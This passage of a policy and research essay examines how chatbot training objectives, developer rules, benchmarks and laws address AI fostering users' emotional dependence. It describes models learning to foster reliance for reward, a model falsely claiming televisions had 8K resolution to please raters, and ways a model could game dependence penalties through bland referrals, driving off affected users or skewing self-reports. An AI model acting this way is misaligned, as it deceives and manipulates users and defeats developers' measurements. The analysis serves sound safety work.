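The last two limits still include any effect of events that happened around the time people began using a chatbot more. Trials avoid that problem, and the French trial also found that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. It tested light use over a month, while Folk and Dunn followed people's own use over a year. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes some harm to the average user more believable than either result alone. It is much weaker evidence about the few hundred people in OpenAI's records who regularly talked to ChatGPT about their feelings.

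## Writing non-dependence into a training objective

Researchers don't yet know how much of heavy users' loneliness comes from their chatbots, but a developer doesn't need to know this to stop rewarding a model for adding to it. A non-dependence objective is a training goal or constraint meant to stop a model from gaining reward by making users need it. It could take several mathematical forms, most of them developed for recommender systems or for AI in general.

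We can test an objective on the case of the woman who quarreled with her sister. At a discount factor of 0.95, the assistant earns a reward of about 6.90 for comforting her session after session and about 4.17 for a referral that leads her back to her sister. The objective helps in her case if it closes this gap of 2.73.

### Leaving return visits out of the reward

The simplest option is to set γ to 0 between sessions and pay no bonus for coming back:

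reward = score of the current session

Comforting and referring then both earn 1, and raters' preferences decide between the replies. The developer doesn't need new data or a theory of what makes a good social life.

However, the incentive can return when the company chooses between versions. Suppose people like her write once a week. After four weeks, 66% of those the assistant comforted would still be using it, compared with 41% of those it referred. Even if only 3% of users had such problems, overall retention would be about 0.7 percentage points higher for a version that always comforted than for one that always referred. A test with about 65,000 users per version would usually detect that difference. The company would then release the version that refers nobody, even though γ was 0 throughout training.

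Krueger and colleagues, whose learners picked up long-term strategies through this kind of selection, tried a remedy they call context swapping. They moved each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so if a learner gave up reward now for more later, the next learner in that copy got the benefit. For an assistant, this would mean switching each user to a different version every session, so that a version that fostered reliance raised the other versions' return visits as much as its own. Swapping nearly eliminated the long-term strategies in two very simple tests, except when the groups of learners were small and selection was frequent. It did not work well in their toy news recommender. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran that recommender and found that swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first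 but led to more drift in the end.

A company could instead stop using retention to choose releases, or at least weigh it against other factors. Nie and colleagues recommend monitoring social chatbots on several measures because any single one can be misleading. One of those measures could be how much a chatbot displaces users' contact with other people.

A reward limited to one conversation can also favor bonding. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes training a companion on the sum of two scores, one for empathy and one for sounding human. *RLVER* (2025) describes training a model on simulated users' emotions, with a prompt that tells it to improve its friend's mood or make their relationship closer. Either reward can produce a very attractive confidant without counting return visits.

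### Putting a price on lost contact

A developer could also subtract a penalty for displacement:

objective = reward − λD

D is the predicted number of human contacts that the user loses because of the assistant, discounted in the same way as the reward. λ (lambda) is the reward the model loses for each lost contact.

Suppose the woman writes once a week, and she has one fewer phone call with another person every two weeks while the assistant handles the problem without referring her. That is half a lost contact per session, so D is 0.5 × 6.90, or about 3.45. The referral displaces no contact, so it earns more reward only if λ × 3.45 exceeds 2.73, which requires λ to be above about 0.79. To favor the referral, the developer therefore has to treat one lost phone call as at least as bad as losing about 79% of a session's reward.

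If the measure catches only half of the displacement, λ must exceed about 1.58.

| λ | Comforting, D measured in full | Comforting, half of D measured | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.90 | 6.90 | 4.17 |
| 0.5 | 5.17 | 6.03 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 5.17 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.45 | 4.17 |
| 3 | −3.45 | 1.72 | 4.17 |

No single λ suits every product. For the companion-app user whose recovery cut the expected reward from 6.90 to 1.23, λ would have to exceed about 1.64 even with a perfect measure. But a developer can't choose a very high λ to be safe, because once λ passes 2, a session that appears to displace half a contact earns a negative reward. If a referral isn't possible, the model then maximizes its reward by driving the user away. A high λ also magnifies measurement errors, so people like Ruth, who rehearses difficult conversations and then has them, would suffer if the measure mistook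 their practice for withdrawal.

The closest test of such a penalty comes from recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement shifted users' tastes in ways that made them more predictable. The researchers then added two terms to the objective. One estimated how much users would have liked the same items with their original tastes, and the other how much they would have liked them with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

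| | Trained for engagement | Trained with the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by tastes under random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The added terms worked, at a cost of about 30% of engagement. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company might not.

In practice, a developer would have to predict these changes from past behavior. When Carroll and colleagues did so with a learned model of users, the model's estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly but overrated the manipulative one, giving it a combined score of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. If a learned estimate of D erred in the same direction, it would understate the harm in the cases where the penalty matters most.

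### Setting a limit instead of a price

Most people would find it hard to say how many sessions a phone call is worth. It may be easier to say how much displacement is too much:

maximize reward, subject to D ≤ limit

Training can find λ by itself. After each round, it raises λ if D is over the limit and lowers it if D is under, without letting it fall below 0:

new λ = old λ + step × (D − limit)

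Suppose the limit is 1 and the step is 0.1. The model starts by comforting the woman every time, so D is 3.45 and λ rises by about 0.24 a round. After four rounds λ is about 0.98, and the model switches to referring her. D drops to 0, λ falls by 0.1 a round, and two rounds later comforting her scores higher again. In this simple case λ keeps fluctuating around 0.79, and the model refers her about 71% of the time, just often enough to meet the limit on average.

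A limit on average lost contacts needs the same data as a fixed penalty, and if the measure detects only half of the displacement, the limit allows twice as much as the developer intended. An average can also hide severe harm to a few users. A limit of 0.05 lost contacts a week per user would allow 99% of users to lose none and 1% to lose five. This is a realistic worry because Williams and colleagues found that models can learn to treat a vulnerable 2% of users differently from everyone else. A developer could apply the limit to the worst-affected users instead, but would then need accurate estimates for small groups, which are much harder to get.

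### Scoring replies as if ties could not change

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the incentive instead of outweighing it. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A user's friendships fit this description well. Under their path-specific objective, a reply gets credit for all its effects except those that pass through the delicate part:

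score = expected reward if the reply has its other effects, but ties develop as they would have after a default reply

In the paper's example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route gives a reward of 10 but a person is in the way, and the long route gives a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so pushing doesn't increase that reward and the agent goes the long way. If the person happens to fall in, the agent takes the short route, so it still responds to the delicate state (the person's position) without trying to control it.

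The same method removes the incentive to take the woman's side against her sister. In the earlier example, doing so raised the expected reward from 4.17 to 4.82 because it might weaken her ties and make her return more often. If the score is calculated as if her ties stay strong, both policies earn 4.17, and even a small loss of approval makes the one-sided advice score lower.

The objective may still penalize the referral, depending on why she returns less often. If it is because she now has her sister to talk to, the objective excludes that effect, and the referral scores 6.90, the same as comforting. If it is because the quarrel is over and she feels better, the effect runs through her distress, which the developer has not marked as delicate, and the referral still scores 4.17. The developer could mark her distress as delicate too, but the objective would then not reward the model for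 relieving it.

The score is also very hard to estimate from data because it depends on how the user's ties to other people would have developed after a reply she never got. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single step, so the developer needs a simulator or strong assumptions. They suggest simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or holding that state at its current value. All three reduced the drift in users' interests in the toy recommender with little loss of accuracy.

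None stopped the drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Friendships may not be stable. A pleasant assistant available every evening could displace them even if it had no incentive to.

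### Asking users after a break

The remaining option is to reward what people endorse later:

reward = the user's rating of the assistant's help, given after some weeks without it

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that later ratings can train a better model. They trained small Llama models to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. When the evaluator rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' outcomes got worse. In one case, a customer wanted an 8K television, and the model claimed that two of the three on offer had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then simulated what happened after each choice and showed the evaluator the result before asking for a rating. The model trained this way said that none of the televisions qualified, and customers' outcomes improved.

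The method works even if the simulated outcomes are somewhat wrong, because the advice can't influence them. Raising someone's hopes doesn't improve a model's rating if the person gives the rating after the television arrives. But checking a television's resolution is much easier than predicting whether two sisters will later be on speaking terms, so a developer concerned with dependence would probably need to ask real people.

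Some evidence suggests that asking users later would change their answers. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions lost most of their early lead over cold ones. They conclude that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, systematically overstate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking. But the people in that trial were still using the AI. People who gave up Facebook for a month valued it less afterward, which suggests that a break could reveal more than waiting alone.

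The break has to be long enough for reliance to fade. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models reliance on an adviser as growing with each message that cultivates it and decaying when those messages stop. If reliance fell by 5% a day, a made-up rate, about half would remain after two weeks and a fifth after a month. Nobody has measured the real rate for assistants.

A single rating after a month also doesn't show how much each of hundreds of replies contributed to the outcome. *Position* suggests training a second model to predict the eventual outcome from a conversation in progress. Each reply then gets credit for how much it raises the prediction. If the developer sets this up correctly, the intermediate predictions cancel out when the credits are added up, leaving only the final outcome. The credits therefore speed up learning without changing which behavior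 is best.

Missing answers could badly distort the ratings. Suppose 80 of 100 users would endorse the assistant and 20 would regret using it. If half of the satisfied users reply to the survey but only a fifth of the others do, the developer would see 91% approval instead of 80%. The most dependent users would also be the least willing to take a break.

Finally, the user's preferences may have changed by the time he gives the later rating, a problem that Carroll and colleagues raised. If Tom now prefers life without his brother, his later rating will favor the assistant. A cautious developer could reward only what Tom would approve of both before and after the change, but that would also penalize an assistant that helped him leave a bad relationship he once wanted to keep.

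### Measuring displaced contact

A penalty or limit is only as good as its estimate of D. Self-report is the most direct source. A short survey could ask how often users spoke to friends or relatives last week and whom they told first about the last thing that upset them. The second question would identify users who still see their friends but no longer confide in them. People forget and round their answers, but comparisons between groups remain useful as long as they do so equally in every group.

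Transcripts are cheaper but contain much less of the evidence a developer needs. Nguyen and colleagues' coders marked displacement as a harm only once in the companion chats they studied. Half of the histories with usable timestamps covered no more than about two and a half hours, far too little to show someone gradually losing touch with a friend.

AI judges can more easily rate the assistant's behavior. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested eight assistants in 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges, with a language model playing users who became steadily more attached. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals, including whether it endorsed the assistant as a substitute for people. Where dependence was at issue, ordinary empathy toward a distressed user scored 1, so only replies that encouraged dependence should have scored 2 or 3.

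The two judges' overall scores had a correlation of 0.80 across all the conversations, but an average of only 0.47 within a single assistant. The lower figure is the relevant one because training compares replies from the same model. On the substitution signal, the closest to displacement, the correlation across all replies was 0.49. The judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, and in seven of those they disagreed about the direction of the effect. A model trained against one of these judges could easily learn that judge's quirks.

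The wording of a judge's instructions also affects which behavior gets flagged. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests whether an assistant encourages human relationships, but only when the user mentions something like loneliness or a family conflict. The judge flags replies that present the assistant as a replacement for people or support the user's withdrawal from them. An assistant that comforts a lonely user every night and never mentions anyone else could therefore pass. The judge must also ignore the behavior if the user asked for a companion or best-friend roleplay, which excludes many conversations on the products with the strongest incentive to cultivate dependence.

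A randomized holdout comes closest to measuring D itself. The company gives a random group of users a different version, perhaps one that makes more referrals, and surveys both groups about their contacts. If weekly contacts have a standard deviation of 5 across people, detecting an average difference of half a contact would take about 1,600 people per group. If only 3% of users lost half a contact, the average difference would be 0.015, and detecting it would take about 1.7 million people per group. A company could survey far fewer people by including only those who use the assistant for emotional support, as long as it selected them before assigning the versions. It could then train a model on the results to predict which replies displace contact, and use that prediction as D.

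All of this requires sensitive information about users and about friends who never agreed to take part. *Position* recommends optional follow-ups that collect as little as possible, and points out that engagement data already shape people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. That is a fair reply to the claim that measurement is too intrusive, but the data could still be misused. A model that predicts which users will drift away from their friends also predicts which will be easiest to retain, so the company would have to keep that model away from the teams responsible for growth.

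### Why the measure needs a baseline

People see less of their friends for many reasons, such as exams or a new baby. Suppose the woman had four contacts a week in the autumn and three in January, while similar people using a different version of the assistant went from four to three and a half. Her contact fell by one a week, but the assistant displaced only half of that, so a penalty based on the raw drop would be twice as large as it should be. Worse, the model would learn that helping people who have just moved house or lost a job leads to larger penalties.

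The choice of baseline is partly a value judgment. Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that showed random items, but an assistant that gave random replies would be a useless comparison. A developer could compare its assistant with having no assistant at all, which would penalize any harm the assistant did, even if its predecessor did more. Or the developer could compare it with a plain assistant that helps with tasks and does not try to build a relationship, but this would ignore any displacement that both assistants caused. Having no assistant is the better baseline for measuring total harm, but it is difficult to keep people away from every chatbot for long. The plain assistant is more practical, and it isolates the harm that the developer can change through its choices about personality and training.

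### How a model could game the objective

The easiest way to game the objective is the reflex referral, a routine suggestion to talk to someone. Suppose the developer sets λ to 1 and records displacement, D, as zero whenever a reply includes one. A referral that the woman acts on earns 4.17, while one that she ignores earns 6.90 because she keeps coming back. The reply that earns the most therefore offers the same comfort as before and adds a suggestion so bland that nobody follows it. Counting referrals in training would encourage this, so the developer needs to measure whether people's contact with others changes.

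A model can also lower the measured loss of social contact by being cold enough to drive away the users who are losing it. Suppose 95 of 100 users lose no contact and five lose two contacts a week each, for an average loss of 0.1. If the model is so curt that those five leave, the average among the remaining users falls to zero, even if none of the five has regained any contact. The developer can weaken this incentive by continuing to survey everyone who was using the product at the start, including those who left.

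If D depends on self-report, the assistant can influence what users report. It might remind them shortly before the survey that chatting with a cashier counts as social contact, or praise them for mentioning friends, so that they mention friends more often without seeing them more. Surveying users outside the product, at times the model can't predict, would help. So would asking about specific events, such as who came to dinner on Sunday, because those answers are harder to exaggerate than a general account of how sociable one has been. But preventing one kind of manipulation can lead to another, as Williams and colleagues found when they filtered their training data.

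### Paternalism and people with no one to turn to

Some people want less company, and others have relatives they are right to avoid. A developer that penalizes lost contact is judging how its users should live. This objection is strongest against a penalty or a limit on lost contact, because both treat human contact as good by default. It is much weaker against leaving return visits out of the reward, or keeping the model's effects on users' relationships from counting toward it, because those changes only stop the model from earning more reward when friendships weaken. Asking users after a break relies on their own judgment, though the developer still decides when and what to ask.

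*Position* proposes an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them, or challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback, and users could overrule it. *Position* concedes that defaults and labels would still steer people. A bigger weakness is that Tom would probably never turn such a mode on, because he doesn't think he has a problem. A reasonable compromise would be to remove the reward for return visits for everyone, since that takes away nothing users asked for, and to make any active push toward other people optional.

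A badly measured penalty could seriously harm people who have no one to turn to. Vecchione and colleagues quote one person who couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate a therapy service offered. Another wished for somebody to talk to and had only the chatbot. If D means contact that the assistant displaced, it is close to zero for these users, so the penalty barely affects them. If the developer instead measures hours of use or personal disclosure, these users will look like the worst cases, and the model will learn to respond coldly to them.

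Even an accurate measure might miss friendships that never form. A lonely person who gets by with an assistant may feel less need to join a club or accept a neighbor's invitation, and so never meet someone who would have become a friend next year. A month-long holdout would not detect that. This is a reason to run some holdouts for much longer, though not a good reason to withhold comfort in the meantime.

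### What researchers have trained so far

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a chatbot with a penalty or limit based on displaced human contact or on users' endorsement after a break. The closest method for language models comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested it on consumer advice. Anthropic's training on relationship advice graded single replies and did not measure whether users kept their friends.

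*INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behavior, found that models maintained boundaries less often as users became more vulnerable. They readily explained their limits to users who claimed that the AI was growing or learning, but not to users who were becoming dependent on it. The paper called for research on training that would fix this. A year later, *Position* argued that existing alignment work still does not make long-term well-being a training target.

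Training may affect how much an assistant encourages attachment. Singh and colleagues found that assistants from the same company encouraged attachment to similar degrees, while those from different companies differed much more. This suggests that a company's training methods matter more than model size, although the sample was small, with eight assistants from four companies.

Researchers could first test the objectives on simulated users by extending the simulation from Williams and colleagues. Each simulated user would have a few friends, and would have less reason to return to the assistant when those friendships were strong. Researchers could then train one copy of a model under each objective and count how many friendships survive. The simulated friendships would only be as realistic as their design, but an objective that failed to protect them would be a poor candidate for training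 assistants that real people use.

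## Developer rules, tests and laws against fostering dependence

OpenAI and Anthropic each train their models on a document that describes how an assistant should behave, and both documents cover dependence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section called "Respect real-world ties", whose main rule bars the assistant from any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The assistant also may not start flirting or escalate emotional closeness, and it should help users with big decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, without deciding for them.

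OpenAI added this section in October 2025 and gave it "root" authority, the highest of five levels. Neither users nor companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can override it, so a company that makes a companion app can't legitimately instruct the model to discourage users from seeing friends. But OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

The section includes sample replies. In one example, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends because the friends never understand. The acceptable reply suggests telling the friends how the user feels or talking to someone else they trust. The unacceptable reply agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me". In another example, where a user feels lonely tonight, the acceptable reply is sympathetic, offers to talk and asks what would help, but doesn't mention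 any other person. That is a good answer for one evening, but an assistant that gave it every evening for a year would never refer the user to anyone else, even though it wouldn't turn them against anyone.

A separate root rule prohibits the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this as part of a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The effect of that commitment depends largely on who decides which time is beneficial. The rule also does little to address the incentive problem, because a model can learn to make fewer referrals without aiming to keep users. If OpenAI chose between two versions of a model by how many people returned each day, both versions could obey the rule.

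OpenAI's rules for teenagers are stricter. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), when talking with users under 18, the assistant should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings. An OpenAI representative told The Next Web that the assistant also shouldn't call itself a friend. OpenAI applies these rules automatically to anyone it estimates is under 18.

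### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging. It permits reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and can reasonably keep asking. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

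Askell and colleagues also explain why they don't simply require referrals. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this did the person no good, Claude might learn that it was the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and this could affect its behavior elsewhere. The worry is plausible, but the constitution cites no experiment to support it. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on OpenAI's October 2025 changes, supports the changes but raises a related concern that they focus too much on avoiding bad publicity and make the model somewhat less helpful as a result.

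The two documents lead to the same judgment about Ruth, whose rehearsals result in real conversations with her manager, but they could lead to different judgments about Tom, who no longer calls his brother. If his evenings with the assistant have reduced his desire for human company, the relationship breaks OpenAI's rule even if he is content. Anthropic's standard gives more weight to his contentment, and he might sincerely endorse the arrangement because it has changed what he wants. Claude may still infer that the dependence isn't in his interest, but only from what he happens to mention.

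OpenAI's rule is easier to check because anyone can compare a reply with its examples. Anthropic's standard suits people with nobody to turn to, for whom a routine referral is useless. It is also easier to appear to meet, since almost any comforting reply can show some concern for the user's other support. Fostering dependence is not one of the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution, the few things Claude must never do. Both documents mostly govern what the assistant writes, and neither commits its developer to finding out whether users see less of their friends.

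### OpenAI's test of emotional reliance

OpenAI has tested for emotional reliance since October 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI defines this as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Language models grade the replies, and the score is the share that do not break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards across several kinds of sensitive conversation. On the emotional-reliance test, the share of acceptable replies rose from about 50% to 97%. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 50% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's ordinary replies had encouraged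 dependence.

In the next release, both GPT-5.1 models scored slightly below the versions they replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. This makes the test harder and more realistic than a single question, because a model has to break a pattern of bad replies, not just avoid starting one.

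OpenAI also estimated how often bad replies occurred when it tried the models on real users. GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor on this measure, with high statistical confidence, although it had done worse on the difficult conversations. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed worse on both, but the result from real users was uncertain. A model can improve for most people while getting worse in the long, intense conversations where dependence is most likely, and an average over all users would not show this.

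OpenAI released both models and said it would investigate. Earlier that year, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it had promised to block releases over behavioral problems. A slight decline on a hard test may not have justified blocking a release, but OpenAI did not say how large a decline would.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate set of tests for users under 18. Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including emotional reliance, but improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so the scores don't measure how Astra treats lonely adults.

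Anthropic has published less on this subject. Its *Protecting well-being of users* focuses on suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy, but a model could do well in both areas and still become a user's only confidant.

### How many users show heightened attachment

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people.

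The true number could be much higher or lower. If attached users showed a sign of it in only one week out of four, 0.6% of regular users would be attached. But if OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand each week, those mistakes would account for two thirds of the 0.15%. The estimate also depends on what people write to ChatGPT, so Tom would probably not be counted if he never mentioned his brother.

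### Public benchmarks

*INTIMA* gives a model 368 prompts, one at a time, based on Reddit users' accounts of their AI companions. Another language model, Qwen-3-32B, labels each reply. Four labels cover behavior that reinforces companionship: flattery, acting human, keeping the user engaged beyond what they need, and presenting AI as superior to people. Four others cover behavior that maintains boundaries, such as directing the user to human support or refusing to play a human role. A reply can receive several labels, so one that suggests calling a friend and then begs the user to stay would receive labels of both kinds. In the original tests, every model, including Gemma 3 and Claude 4, reinforced companionship more often than it maintained boundaries.

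The label for engagement covers teasers, which a test of emotional reliance could miss. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". Some companion apps drop similar hints when users say goodbye. The notes don't explain the source of the phrasing, which may have come from training on users' responses or from the many web pages written to attract clicks.

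HumaneBench, released in November 2025 by the group Building Humane Technology, covers a wider range of principles, including healthy relationships and respect for users' attention. It uses about 800 scenarios, and three AI models judge the replies. The group tested each model as it usually behaves, then with instructions to put well-being first, and then with instructions to disregard it. Most models became harmful when told to disregard well-being. This matters for companion apps because their makers often write such instructions for a model that another company trained. A root rule like OpenAI's should prevent the problem, but only if the model follows it when other instructions conflict with it.

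### What a single reply can't show

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a single supportive reply can be appropriate, while repeating the same kind of reply reinforces someone's withdrawal from other people. Consider two assistants that comfort a lonely man every night for a month. One suggests on six of those nights that he contact somebody, and the other never does. A test that scores each reply separately will pass both assistants if it accepts comfort and fail both if it requires a referral every time. A developer that trained on the stricter version would get an assistant that tells him to call a friend every night. A better test would measure how often the assistant brings up other people over the month and whether it notices when he stops mentioning them.

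OpenAI's long test conversations reduce this problem but don't remove it. They test whether a model will continue a bad pattern already present in the conversation. A pattern spread over fifty evenings is harder to detect, especially if each conversation is harmless on its own and the model remembers only a few facts from the others.

Developers could test whether an assistant fosters dependence by simulating a user who returns for sixty sessions, talks about two friends at first, and gradually stops mentioning them. A judge would read all sixty sessions together. This test would cost more than a shorter one and would depend on a realistic simulation, but it would measure the behavior the rules are meant to prevent. It couldn't show what happens to real friendships.

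### Laws in California, New York and China

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the operator must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

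An early version of the bill would also have required operators to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this provision, which was the one that most directly addressed the incentive to foster dependence. From July 2027, operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not whether they use return visits to train or select their models.

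New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers AI companions designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. Operators must tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human when a conversation starts, though this is required no more than once a day. They must repeat the notice at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Operators also need a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general enforces the law, which does not require operators to limit dependence.

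China's draft rules address dependence much more directly. Its internet regulator published them in December 2025 to cover "human-like interactive services", which simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The rules would bar providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. Providers would also have to assess users' dependence, intervene in serious cases, let people leave easily, and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use.

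A ban on a design goal has the same weakness as OpenAI's rule about revenue, because a company can select for dependence without anyone intending it. The duty to assess dependence avoids this weakness, but it requires providers to monitor their users' emotions. Such monitoring seriously intrudes on privacy anywhere, and more so where the state can demand the data.

### General assistants and slow change

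Shi and colleagues make two criticisms of SB 243, the first about which products it covers. They consider its definition reasonably broad but want it to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unambiguously. They argue that coverage should depend on what a system does in practice, because people often begin confiding in an assistant while using it for something else. This seems right, given how few people in the British survey had turned to companion apps.

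They also criticize the law for dealing with separate interactions, when dependence develops over months. At half an hour a night, for example, Tom would spend about 182 hours a year with his assistant without ever reaching a three-hour reminder. The reminder might still help someone in an all-night conversation.

Shi and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Companies would warn new users that talking to an AI may change whom they turn to for support.
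- The assistant would notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support, and would periodically suggest sharing the problem with a friend, relative or professional.
- Companies would stop using engagement metrics for emotional conversations and would limit how much the assistant remembers from them.
- Independent auditors would check whether heavy emotional use goes with less human contact or more loneliness, and would publish the results.

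Separating emotional conversations from engagement metrics is the most promising of these measures because it addresses the cause. But separating them by topic would be hard, because a company that selects versions by overall retention still rewards whatever keeps users coming back, including in personal conversations. Regulators would therefore need to know how the company chooses between versions as well as what it trains on.

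The case for limiting memory is weaker. Memory made little difference to attachment in the British trial, though that trial lasted only a month. An assistant that forgets emotional conversations also can't detect that a user has stopped mentioning his brother. The audits would be useful, but auditors would learn more from randomized comparisons than from correlations. Regulators could require large companies to run these comparisons.

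Nguyen and colleagues prefer graduated interventions. An assistant might first ask about the user's other sources of support, then suggest a break if the pattern continued. This is more proportionate than interrupting everyone, but it requires a reliable detector. Theirs missed the few users who said they needed other people less.

### Do reminders, breaks and referrals work?

Little direct evidence shows that the reminders in these laws change behavior. OpenAI has added break reminders for long sessions and shows them more often to teenagers, but *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* gives no figures on whether people stop when reminded.

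Telling people that they are talking to an AI probably does little to reduce its influence. Experiments on AI labels suggest that a repeated notice could make the AI somewhat less comforting without making it less persuasive. A user whom the AI had convinced that her sister was selfish could remain just as sure of it. Most people who use a companion app already know that it isn't human, so they learn nothing new from the notice.

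The evidence on breaks is better, but it comes from the trials in which people agreed to give up Facebook or AI assistants for a known number of weeks. Those trials don't support break pop-ups, which are a very different intervention because a user can dismiss them in a second.

Referrals can backfire when the help isn't available, as with the woman who despaired because she couldn't afford a therapist. Suggesting that she call a friend might have helped her more, and would at least have cost her nothing. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether the assistant suggests a named friend, a professional or nobody, and asking users a week later whom they talked to.

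Stricter rules may also send the most attached users elsewhere. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who try to preserve their ChatGPT companions after model updates change the companions' behavior. Some write instructions to restore the old personality, and others move the companion to another platform. If a developer made its assistant less willing to act as a partner, attachment could therefore fall among its users while some continued the same relationship on an app with fewer safeguards.
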